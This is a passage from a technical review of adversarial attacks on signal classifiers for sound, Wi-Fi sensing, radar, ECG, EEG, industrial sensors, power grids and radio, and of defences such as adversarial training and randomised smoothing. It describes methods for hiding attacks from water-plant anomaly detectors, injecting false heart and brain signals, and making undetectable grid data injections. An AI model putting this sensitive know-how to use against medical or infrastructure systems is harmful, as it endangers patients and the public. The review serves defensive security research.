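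Some attackers can use audible changes as long as the listener doesn't notice the command. Most speech recognisers first reduce the sound to a few features that engineers chose to imitate human hearing. The imitation is imperfect, so a sound can keep the features of speech while people hear only noise. These attacks on processing steps transfer well between speech systems.

Playing a sound through a loudspeaker is easier in one way than transmitting a radio perturbation. The attacker usually plays the recording and the perturbation together, so the microphone receives

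$$z=h*(x+r)+n,$$

where h describes the room's echoes and the response of the equipment. The two parts stay aligned, as they do when a radio sender perturbs its own signal. To allow for the echoes, an attacker can measure how several rooms respond to a short sound and average the loss over them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on speaker verification that used such room responses. It also lists physical attacks on speech recognisers that required the model's weights, such as CommanderSong (2018) and Metamorph (2020), and one that did not, Devil's Whisper (2020).

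The alignment would disappear if the attacker targeted live speech, because the perturbation would come from a different place than the voice and the attacker could not know the words in advance. At 1,000 Hz, sound has a wavelength of 34 cm, so moving the loudspeaker 17 cm farther away would reverse the perturbation's sign relative to the voice. A recogniser that uses only the strength of each frequency would be less sensitive to this shift, for the same reason that spectrogram models are.

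*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested a recent attack on 100 English sentences from three speakers. The attack alters the speech's features, then turns them back into sound with a program called a vocoder. The researchers played the altered speech through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded it with smartphones. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played and recorded the same way, so the loudspeaker and room could not explain the increase. The phones faced the loudspeaker, the volume stayed constant, and any wrong word counted as an error.

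Attacks in which the attacker chooses the sentence the model transcribes have also worked over the air. The strongest example is still the songs with hidden commands that Fang and colleagues played to Siri and Alexa, though many listeners could hear speech in them. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear attacks that work over the air, and studies how much less effective these attacks become when made quieter or better hidden.

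Research on voice identification has used even more favourable conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) built a dataset from 10,300 recordings of 103 English speakers. The microphone was 30 cm from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. This separated the effects of the equipment from those of background noise, but it meant the attacks did not have to work in an ordinary room.

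### Wi-Fi sensing

Radio waves can reveal what people are doing even when nobody carries a transmitter. A moving body changes the reflections in a room, and a model can learn which pattern of changes means walking, falling or breathing. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* separates attacks that alter the stored measurements from attacks that alter the signal itself, and finds that most earlier research altered the stored measurements. That requires access to the sensing device, which someone trying to stop a hidden device from tracking people would rarely have.

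The alternative is to alter the preamble from which a device estimates its channel, as DeepGuard does. If the router sends the expected value x at one frequency and the device receives hx, dividing by x gives the channel h. If the router instead sends x + b while the device still divides by x, the measurement becomes

$$\hat h=\frac{h(x+b)}{x}=h\left(1+\frac{b}{x}\right).$$

The device's model treats the difference as a change in the room. Many of these models use only the channel's amplitude, |h| · |1 + b/x|, so the router scales the measurement by the same factor whatever the channel's phase. This avoids the problem of random phase, which makes it so difficult to perturb someone else's radio signal.

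Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, built a system called GRAW on this principle. The main difficulty is timing, because the router has to alter each preamble before the rest of the person's movement has happened, without information about when the model's window of measurements starts or how long it is.

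GRAW deals with this in two stages. It first trains a surrogate model on earlier channel recordings and uses a gradient method to compute a perturbation for each complete recording. It then trains a small network to approximate those perturbations using only the five most recent channel measurements. The small network can run during the movement and takes 0.6 milliseconds per update.

Several receiving antennas make the task harder. Each has its own channel, so h becomes a list of numbers, and the attacker would like to change that list by some chosen amounts a. But each transmitting antenna can send only one value of b at a given frequency. GRAW uses the value whose effect is closest to the desired one:

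$$b=x\,\frac{h\cdot a}{\lVert h\rVert_2^2}.$$

This compromise cost less than 2 dB compared with an idealised router that could send a separate preamble to each receiving antenna.

The researchers then transmitted altered preambles between two software-defined radios with two antennas each. At a PSR of −4 dB, GRAW cut the model's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of packets still arrived intact. The bit error rate was 3 in 10,000, but most of the errors fell in the few packets whose channel estimate was badly wrong. Spread evenly, the same errors would have corrupted about nine in ten packets of 1,000 bytes. At −2 dB, the model did no better than guessing among five activities.

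These perturbations are much stronger than most used against radio classifiers. Kim and colleagues define PSR by amplitude, so if they convert it to decibels in the usual way, −4 dB means the perturbation has 63% of the preamble's amplitude. They compare GRAW with other calculated perturbations but not with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from how the perturbation is calculated rather than from its size. "Zero-knowledge" in the title means the attack needs no knowledge of the target model, but GRAW still needs labelled channel recordings of the activities it is meant to hide.

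Standard Wi-Fi chips don't let software alter the preamble, so manufacturers would have to build this ability into their routers. Kim and colleagues intend it as a privacy feature, but the same kind of change could harm people who rely on sensing. In *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed perturbations against Wi-Fi systems that identify users and monitor breathing, and accounted for synchronisation errors and distortion on the way to the receiver.

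### Radar

A radar transmits a known waveform and detects its echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its change in frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the object's speed. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* traces attacks on radio-based activity recognition to a study of a Doppler sensor, which laid the groundwork for research on Wi-Fi and on millimetre-wave radar, a short-wavelength type that can detect small movements.

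An attacker could alter a radar's stored data, reflect its signal differently or transmit a signal of their own. Power favours the transmitter. An echo spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, while a signal sent from beside the object spreads out only once. If the radar and the attacker transmit with effective powers P_r and P_a in each other's direction, the ratio at the radar is

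$$\mathrm{PSR}=10\log_{10}\left(\frac{P_a}{P_r}\cdot\frac{4\pi R^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where R is the distance and σ is the object's radar cross-section, the area that describes how strongly it reflects. For a cross-section of 1 m² at 5 m, the attacker could reach a PSR of −10 dB with about one three-thousandth of the radar's effective power. The advantage grows with distance.

Precision is much harder. The radar compares what it receives with its own waveform, so a different waveform mostly adds noise. A timing error of 6.7 nanoseconds moves a false echo by a metre. A reflecting object avoids both problems because it returns the radar's own waveform at the right time, but it can only reshape the echo through its surface, position or movement. A perturbation computed from gradients on stored data may therefore require an echo that no object could produce.

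### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line that rises and falls with each beat. Models search ECGs for irregular rhythms. Some of these ECGs come from watches and implanted monitors, which record more than doctors would have time to read in full.

Image attacks leave an obvious mark on these traces. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (when limited by the largest change) move samples up or down in equal steps, which puts small square corners on a line that should be smooth. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, work that *Nature Medicine* published in 2020, removed these corners by optimising a smoothed perturbation. They started with adjustable values θ and averaged each value with its neighbours, using five bell-shaped weightings K₁ to K₅ of different widths:

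$$x'=x+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta*K_i.$$

The attack computes its gradient through the smoothing step, so it optimizes the perturbation to fool the model after smoothing. Smoothing a perturbation only after it has been optimized could remove the details that fooled the model.

The attack targeted a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. The network averaged 88% accuracy across the three heart-rhythm classes. The attack, which had full access to the network, changed 74% of its correct diagnoses.

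Han and colleagues asked two specialists to compare 250 altered traces with the originals. On average, the specialists judged that both traces belonged to the same diagnostic class in 246.5 of the pairs, so the alterations had not changed the medical meaning. In another test, the specialists had to tell which trace in a pair was altered. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary projected gradient descent and 62% for the smoothed version, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 pairs and two specialists, the 62% is probably not just luck, which means smoothing made the alterations hard to see but still sometimes detectable.

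*ECGadv* (2019) reached a similar result by including smoothness in the attack's objective. Cardiologists labelled 12 original ECG traces and 36 altered ones in random order, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. In a separate comparison, most people found changes chosen for smoothness harder to notice than those chosen for low power. Limiting the power of a change is natural for radio, but power is a poor measure of how different two traces look.

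### Who could alter a heart trace?

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021), Ono, Sugawara and colleagues considered who would gain from a false diagnosis. A patient might hide an irregular rhythm to avoid the cost of treatment. Hospital staff might fake one to charge for procedures, and a manufacturer could hide a circuit in the monitor. Insurers and pharmacies could profit too, but would need help from someone with access to the device. Han and colleagues add that someone might want to bias a clinical trial.

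Ono and colleagues then tested an attack on a real monitor. Their target classified each heartbeat separately, after software had filtered the trace and cut it into beats. They designed a short universal perturbation b that would also work at any position in the beat:

$$\max_b\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[\log P(t\mid x+T_s b)\big]-\lambda\sum_{f\notin F}\lvert B(f)\rvert.$$

Here T_s shifts the waveform by a random amount s, t is the diagnosis the attacker wants, and B(f) is the waveform's strength at frequency f. The last term penalises frequencies outside F, the 0.5 to 50 Hz band that the filter lets through. The researchers also limited the waveform's height, because a tall one would make the software detect extra heartbeats.

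In software, a waveform designed to imitate one type of premature beat succeeded 65% of the time. Another, designed to imitate premature beats from the heart's lower chambers, succeeded 56% of the time, but its height had to be 40% of the trace's full range.

For the hardware test, the researchers added the waveforms to the wire between an ECG sensor and the computer while a healthy participant wore the electrode. They ran ten two-minute trials for each type and injected 40 waveforms per trial. On average, about five extra beats per trial received the first false diagnosis and three received the second, so around one injection in ten had the intended result.

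The second waveform caused more errors than these figures suggest, because many beats received a wrong label other than the intended one. The share of beats that the model labelled normal fell from 92% without an injection to 70% with it. The researchers did not inject a random waveform of the same height, which might also have caused errors.

Ono and colleagues conclude that the most likely attacker is a hospital staff member who can handle the monitor and knows the model. They also acknowledge that a specialist looking at the trace would notice the injected waveforms, so the attack depends on no specialist checking it.

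### Brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. Models use it to detect epileptic seizures, estimate emotions or operate brain–computer interfaces, which let people type or steer a device without moving. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training* (2024) describes earlier attacks that made a brain-operated speller output a character the attacker chose. It warns that other attacks could cause accidents or the misdiagnosis of patients with impaired consciousness.

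Many developers of EEG models now start with a public encoder, a network trained on large collections of EEG recordings, and adapt it to their own task. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use the public encoder against a private model built on it. The attacker had no access to the private model but did have 20 labelled recordings of each class the model was trained to recognise.

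The method runs these recordings through the encoder and averages the outputs for each class to get a typical point p_c. Before averaging, it rescales the outputs so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a great deal count for less. It then scores a new recording's output z by its angle to each point and increases the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z,p_y))}{\sum_c\exp(\cos(z,p_c))},$$

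where y is the correct class. The gradient passes only through the public encoder. The researchers took one fast-gradient-sign step of 0.1 on signals scaled to a variance of 1, which gives a PSR of −20 dB.

The table shows results for an encoder called Neuro-GPT, tested on people whose recordings were not in the training data. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is accuracy calculated for each class and then averaged. Some private models kept the encoder fixed and trained only a final layer, while others fine-tuned the whole network.

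| Task | Private model | No attack | Gaussian noise | Attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | Final layer only | 41% | 41% | 16% | 25% |
| Imagined movement | Fine-tuned | 55% | 54% | 39% | 25% |
| Emotion | Final layer only | 46% | 46% | 24% | 33% |
| Emotion | Fine-tuned | 53% | 53% | 48% | 33% |
| Seizure detection | Final layer only | 65% | 65% | 7% | 50% |
| Seizure detection | Fine-tuned | 68% | 68% | 63% | 50% |

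Fine-tuning partly protected the private models. Across three general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points when the encoder was fixed and 14 when it was fine-tuned. The attack also worked with labelled recordings from one person in a different dataset, made with different equipment. Cong and colleagues thus found the same weakness in EEG models that appeared in fine-tuned speech models. However, they altered only stored data, and each perturbation required the complete recording and its correct label.

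An attacker who applies a fixed filter would not need the recording. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed such filters in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* and found them effective on three datasets. Someone would still have to put the filter into the equipment or its software.

Radio transmission offers another way in, because an EEG signal measures only microvolts and the electrodes and cables can act as antennas. If a radio wave carries a slow signal a(t) in its amplitude, it has the form (1 + a(t)) cos(ωt). Amplifiers are never perfectly linear, so their output includes a small amount of the square of their input. The slow part of that square is

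$$\tfrac12\big(1+a(t)\big)^2=\tfrac12+a(t)+\tfrac12a(t)^2.$$

The equipment therefore recovers a(t) as if it came from the brain, along with a distorted copy. The distortion matters little for crude interference, but it could spoil a perturbation that depends on its exact shape.

Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, tested signal injection using electrodes on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. They transmitted from about a metre away, and the injected signals appeared in the recording along with extra frequencies caused by distortion. They then scaled the recorded interference to the level of real EEG signals and added it to a seizure dataset in software.

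Hossen and colleagues reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 99% to 20% without using its gradients. Their interference was random noise limited to 4 to 7 Hz, a range in which brain waves occur. A fifth of the recordings were seizures, so the 20% accuracy indicates that the network labelled every recording a seizure. Noise had almost no effect on the Neuro-GPT models at a PSR of −20 dB, but noise about as strong as the brain signal, and in the right frequency range, was enough to cause misclassification.

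Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023), in *Brain-Hack*, injected false brain waves by radio into three kinds of EEG device. They made a speller type any character they wanted, crashed a drone and made a meditation program report a false mental state. This is the clearest demonstration of remote access to a medical-type signal, but the attack supplies a false signal that the model interprets as intended, rather than adding the small calculated changes that define an adversarial perturbation.

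### Industrial plants

A water plant may have dozens of sensors for tank levels, pressures and flows. Local controllers read them and send the values to a central computer, where a model looks for signs of a fault or an attack. An attacker who has broken into a controller or its network connection can change the values without transmitting anything. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) points out that many older devices lack strong security, and that a false reading must stay within the sensor's possible range. For example, a tank level above the top of the tank would obviously be false.

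The readings must also agree with each other. If a pump is off, its flow meter should read zero, and if more water enters a tank than leaves it, the level should rise. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who control only some of the sensors and so cannot make every reading consistent.

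Their target was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It sees only normal readings during training, so it reproduces abnormal ones poorly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared error stays above a threshold. The attacker has already disturbed the plant and wants to hide this, which reverses the usual aim of increasing a model's error:

$$\min_r\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat x_i-(x_i+r_i)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert r\rVert_0\le k.$$

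Here x̂ is the autoencoder's output for the altered readings, and ‖r‖₀ is the number of readings that the attacker changes. The size of each change matters little as long as the result is a normal value for that sensor.

The researchers compared two attacks of their own with the simplest attack, which replays readings from a normal day. The white-box attack repeatedly finds the reading with the largest error and tries other normal values for it. The black-box attack trains its own autoencoder on intercepted normal data and replaces the abnormal readings with that network's output. It does not need to send the detector queries, which might raise an alarm.

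The data came from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and from WADI, a working test plant in Singapore with 82. The table shows recall, the share of attack time steps that the detector flagged. "One controller" means that the attacker could read every sensor but change only those connected to a single controller.

| Attacker's method | Simulated, all sensors | Simulated, one controller | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one controller |
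|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

With one controller in the simulated network, both calculated attacks reduced recall to 0.34, hardly better than replay. At WADI the difference was large, because replaying a few sensors made their readings inconsistent with the rest of the plant, while the white-box attack computed values that fitted the readings it could not change. With a favourable choice of sensors, changing 4 of the 82 reduced recall to 0.12.

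The success of a replay attack seems to depend as much on which sensors the attacker controls as on how many. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay works poorly unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, but their results are more mixed. In one series of tests on the simulated network, replaying readings from fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors caused more alarms than not concealing the attack, but replaying readings from one controller's sensors removed many alarms.

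An operator can also notice an attack when recall is low. If the detector flags 12% of the time steps in an hour-long attack, the operator may still see several minutes of alarms. Whether this happens in most attacks depends on whether the alarms are spread over all of them or concentrated in a few.

The researchers also ran the detector live at WADI while they disturbed the plant in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. It noticed four of the five disturbances, but none when the attack altered the readings to conceal them. The black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of readings, which is fast enough for a plant that samples its sensors every 10 seconds. But the researchers simulated the changes to the readings instead of breaking into the plant's network, and they let the attacker change every sensor's readings. The test therefore did not show whether an attacker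 who could change only some of them would succeed in a running plant.

### Power grids

In a power grid, physical laws link the readings closely enough to show exactly what an attacker with limited access can do. Operators estimate the state of the grid, x, from meter readings z. A common approximation is linear:

$$z=Hx+e,$$

where H describes the network and e is measurement error. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and looks for bad data in the remainder, z − Hx̂. Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings for some false change of state c. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the remainder becomes

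$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat x+c)=z-H\hat x.$$

It is exactly the same as before, so this check cannot detect the change, however large it is. Engineers call this false data injection.

An attacker who controls only some meters also needs Hc to be zero at all the others. If meters at both ends of a power line report 100 megawatts and the attacker raises only one reading to 110, the mismatch reveals the change. When the meters the attacker can't control are enough to determine the whole state, the only solution is c = 0, so no undetectable change exists. Neural detectors learn such relations approximately from data, so the attacker has some room for error and the operator has no comparable guarantee.

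### Comparison with radio

In most of these fields, the attacker controlled the signal's source or its wiring in the most successful physical tests. An attacker using a separate radio transmitter controls neither, so phase and timing matter much more in radio.

| Signal | How an attacker gets access | What limits the perturbation | Strongest physical demonstration | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
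| Radio | Transmits from a distance or alters its own signal | Power, bandwidth and bit errors | A separate transmitter hid one drone model from detectors a few metres away | Unknown phase, timing and channel |
| Sound | Plays an altered recording near the microphone | What listeners notice | Commands hidden in songs worked on Siri and Alexa | Attacks that survive playback are usually audible |
| Wi-Fi sensing and radar | Alters the router's preamble, or reflects or transmits a radar signal | Packet errors for Wi-Fi, possible echoes for radar | GRAW reduced activity recognition to guessing | Control of the router, or an exact match to the radar's waveform |
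| Heart and brain signals | Handles the recorder or injects interference | Smoothness and normal frequencies | About one in ten injected ECG waveforms gave the intended diagnosis; false EEG signals controlled three devices | Physical access for ECG, distortion for EEG |
| Industrial and grid sensors | Breaks into a controller or network | Agreement with the sensors it cannot change | Concealment hid all four disturbances that a detector had otherwise noticed in a live plant, with simulated changes to the readings | Contradictions with untouched sensors |

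## Which defences work, and how well have they been tested?

A defender can train a classifier on perturbed signals, reject suspicious inputs, clean each signal before classifying it, or classify many noisy copies of it and take a vote. Each of these stops some attacks, but an attacker who knows about the defence may get around it, so a defence that has not been tested against such attackers offers little assurance. The filter that Wen and colleagues tested, for example, stopped about half of the older attacks but hardly any designed to get past it.

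### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning and adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting errors. It tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert r_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+r_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner problem is to find the most damaging perturbation for each training signal, and the outer problem is to find weights that limit the damage. Training is slow because the perturbations have to be recomputed whenever the weights change.

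In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) applied adversarial training to a variant of VT-CNN2 and to a residual network, using the 24 modulations in RML2018.01A. They generated the training attacks with seven steps of projected gradient descent and the test attacks with twenty, giving the test attacker full knowledge of the trained model. The table shows accuracy at several perturbation-to-signal ratios (PSRs).

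| Model | Training | No attack | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Residual network | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Residual network | Adversarial, −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
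| Residual network | Adversarial, −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Training at −20 dB lowered the residual network's accuracy on clean signals by 24.7 percentage points and raised its accuracy under an attack of the same strength by 14.8 points. It therefore increases the total number of correctly labelled signals only if attackers perturb more than about 62% of them. For the VT-CNN2 variant, the threshold is about 29%.

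Receiver noise further weakens the case for adversarially training the residual network. After the attacker had computed the perturbation, Maroto and colleagues added noise of equal strength. This raised the ordinary network's accuracy at −20 dB from 17.7% to 25.1%, but barely changed the adversarially trained network's accuracy. With this noise, adversarial training is worthwhile only if attackers perturb about three quarters of the signals or more.

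Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove by training. On RML2016.10a, the adversarially trained model could no longer tell 16-QAM from 64-QAM, and Maroto and colleagues suspect that a perturbation at −20 dB actually turns one into the other. The geometry of the two constellations supports this. If both modulations have the same average power, moving every 16-QAM point onto the nearest 64-QAM point requires a perturbation with a PSR of about −14 dB. Moving each point halfway requires about −20 dB and leaves the signal equally close to both modulations.

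Adversarial training also changed what the model had learned. The researchers computed perturbations that would make the model classify a QPSK signal as BPSK. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model pushed the symbols further towards the two BPSK points, as would be needed to fool an ideal statistical classifier. The perturbation that fooled the ordinary model moved the symbols less, which means the ordinary model was relying on something other than their position.

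How much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy depends on the task. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tried it in 2019, two years before *SafeAMC* presented it as the first defence for modulation classification. Their classifier had to separate only four modulations, and adversarial training raised its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 48% to 77%, while clean accuracy stayed at 99.9%. However, they trained and tested with the same weak attack.

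Adversarial training helps small models less. Zhang and colleagues found that a large adversarially trained transformer was 63% accurate under a projected gradient descent attack at a PSR of −20 dB, while a compact one was 51% accurate. They narrowed the gap by training a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", a method called distillation. Their student copies the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each piece of a signal influences the others. It also reached about 63% accuracy, with 29% of the teacher's parameters.

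A defence can appear to resist gradient attacks only because its gradients are useless to the attacker, a fault called gradient masking. The gradient of the student's loss was less than a quarter the size of an ordinarily trained transformer's, which could indicate masking. But if masking explained the student's resistance, perturbations built on another model should have done more damage than white-box ones. They did less, leaving the student 80% accurate. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only for perturbed signals, so the defence's effect on accuracy with clean signals is unclear.

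In the 2025 vision-transformer study, stronger perturbations still succeeded against the three defended models, with projected gradient descent working almost every time at a PSR of −10 dB.

### Rejecting suspect inputs

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) built a system that can reject a signal instead of classifying it. The system passes the outputs of VT-CNN2's last feature layer to a support vector machine, a classifier that scores each modulation by how close the input lies to known examples. It rejects the signal if the highest score falls below a threshold.

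This works because a perturbation that is small at the input grows as it passes through the layers. By the last layer, a perturbed signal lies much further from the original than a signal with the same amount of random noise. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with added noise and with softened labels, which set the target probability for the right answer at about 91% instead of 100%. They estimated, to first order, that these two measures raised the perturbation an attacker needs by a factor of 1.5, or 3.4 dB.

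The attacker in the tests knew about the defence. It computed gradients through the support vector machine and stopped only when the signal had both a wrong label and a score above the threshold. The table gives accuracy for five of the modulations at an SNR of 10 dB.

| Modulation | −20 dB, no defence | −20 dB, rejection | −10 dB, no defence | −10 dB, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPSK | 2% | 31% | 0% | 2% |
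| 8PSK | 1% | 54% | 0% | 6% |
| 64-QAM | 13% | 59% | 0% | 34% |
| GFSK | 74% | 89% | 1% | 36% |
| PAM4 | 86% | 83% | 37% | 46% |

These figures count a rejected attack as a correct answer. That is reasonable if the monitor's operator wants to know that something is wrong, but a sender who only wants to hide a signal's modulation succeeds if the monitor rejects the signal without labelling it. The threshold also rejects 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have labelled correctly. The attack was adaptive but took only one gradient step, so a stronger one would probably succeed more often.

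### Statistical tests

Instead of judging signals one at a time, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller looked for a change across a group. Besides the test on peak-to-average power, they examined the classifier's softmax output, the list of probabilities it gives to the classes. They reduced each list to its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(x)=-\sum_c p_c(x)\log p_c(x).$$

Clean signals gave confident outputs, with one probability near 1, while the outputs for perturbed signals varied widely. In groups of 50 recordings, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times for each of the four modulations.

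The controls, which compared clean recordings with other clean recordings, were less reassuring. With 50 BPSK recordings in each group, the power test gave a probability of 0.4%, low enough to raise a false alarm under most conventions. The entropy test gave 2% for 16-QAM. With 200 recordings in each group, neither test gave such a low probability.

An attacker could probably defeat the entropy test by pushing each signal well past the decision boundary, so that the model gives the wrong class a high probability. The experiment used only the one-step attack, which is not designed to do this. A new channel could also shift the probabilities without any attack. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect transmission to affect the power test less.

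### Denoising before classification

Liu and colleagues clean each signal with a separate network before it reaches the classifier. They adapted the method, JiT (short for "Just image Transformers"), from image generation. In training, they mix a clean signal x with Gaussian noise n,

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,n,$$

and the network learns to recover x from the mixture. The training loss divides the squared error by (1 − t)², so mistakes on nearly clean signals count most. In use, the network receives a possibly perturbed signal and is told to treat it as a mixture with a chosen t.

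The choice of t is a compromise. At 0.7 the network removes so much that accuracy on clean signals is only 38%. At 0.9 clean accuracy is 80%, but more of each perturbation survives. The researchers settled on 0.85, which gave 70%. They reported that an adversarially trained classifier was about 64% accurate on clean signals and took twelve times as long to train. Under DeepFool at the strongest setting, accuracy was 60% with the denoiser and 30% with adversarial training.

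That comparison is probably unfair to adversarial training, because the attacks seem to have been designed without accounting for the denoiser. At t = 0.7, accuracy under the weakest projected gradient descent attack was 39%, slightly higher than without an attack. At t = 0.85, accuracy was 47% under AutoAttack and 42% under projected gradient descent, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack because it includes an improved version of projected gradient descent. Both results would make sense if the attacker computed perturbations for the classifier alone and the denoiser then disrupted them.

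An adaptive attack would be simple to build because the denoiser is a neural network that runs only once per signal. An attacker who has its weights can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. Until someone runs that test, the results show only how well the denoiser works against attackers who do not know about it.

### Subtracting the perturbation

A universal perturbation is vulnerable because the attacker sends the same pattern every time. A receiver that knows part of a transmission in advance can subtract the known part and average what remains over many transmissions to recover the pattern. It can then remove the pattern from everything else it receives.

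Bahramali and colleagues designed their generator of varied perturbations to defeat this. The generator, G, turns a random number z into a perturbation, and its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_x L\big(\theta,\,x+e^{jp}G(z),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where p is a random phase. A power limit applies to every output, and an extra term rewards the generator for making successive perturbations differ from one another. Another optional term makes them look like Gaussian noise. It comes from a second network that tries to tell the perturbations from real noise while the generator learns to fool it.

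At moderate strength, the noise-like term cut the second network's F1 score, a combined measure of missed detections and false alarms, from 0.99 to 0.61 and made the attack only slightly weaker. A score of 0.5 would mean guessing. Lowering the score to 0.53 weakened the attack much more. This test used a link between a neural encoder and decoder at a PSR of −6 dB, not the modulation classifier.

The researchers then considered defenders with different knowledge. One averages the perturbations from 10,000 known transmissions. Another knows the generator's design and trains a copy on the same data. The best-informed defender has the attacker's own generator, a scenario the researchers regard as unrealistic.

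Averaging the generator's perturbations worked as a defence at first because they were too alike. Once training rewarded differences between them, the average no longer resembled any single perturbation. In a test on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB, with a subtraction defence in place, the generator's perturbations reduced accuracy from 69% to 23%, compared with 67% for a single universal perturbation.

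The figure of 23% does not mean that the generator is three times as damaging as the older attack. Without a defence, the two attacks did about equally well and left VT-CNN2 at least roughly 40% accurate at PSRs up to −10 dB. The defence itself caused part of the loss. A defender who trains a copy of the generator subtracts an estimate r̂ that may have little to do with the actual perturbation r. If the two are unrelated and equally strong, the power left over is

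$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat r\rVert_2^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert_2^2 .$$

The defender doubles the perturbation's power by adding a second perturbation from a network trained to fool the classifier. Bahramali and colleagues found that this made the attack more effective.

A defender who had the attacker's generator removed the attack's effect completely. This is surprising because a different random number should produce a different perturbation. Either the generator's outputs were still very similar, or the defender's random numbers matched the attacker's. The comparison with a single universal perturbation also assumes that the defender can estimate that perturbation well. If it arrived with a new phase each time, simple averaging across transmissions would cancel it out, and the defender would have to measure the phase of every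 transmission.

Adversarial training did not protect the encoder–decoder link from the generator either. At a PSR of −6 dB, the generator could still raise the share of wrongly decoded blocks by a factor of ten thousand, whereas the single perturbation had no real effect.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the only one of these defences with a guarantee against every perturbation below a certain size, including adaptive ones. The monitor makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label.

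Suppose that at least a share p_A of the noisy copies receive the winning label and at most p_B receive any other. A perturbation of length R moves the centre of the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, the boundary of the winning region is flat and at right angles to the movement. The winning share then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The rival's share rises in the same way to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ). The two are equal when

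$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

so no perturbation shorter than this certified radius can change the label.

Take a recording of 128 complex samples with an average power of 1, and let σ be 0.5 for each I and each Q value. The noise power per complex sample is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, which gives an SNR of 3 dB. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and

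$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)=0.64 .$$

The recording's own length is √128 = 11.3. The guarantee therefore holds up to a PSR of

$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.64}{11.3}\approx-25\ \mathrm{dB}.$$

Most of the attacks in radio studies are stronger than that. Writing the calculation in decibels shows why the guarantee is so weak. For N complex samples and p_B = 1 − p_A,

$$\mathrm{PSR}_{\max}=20\log_{10}\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-10\log_{10}(2N)-\mathrm{SNR}.$$

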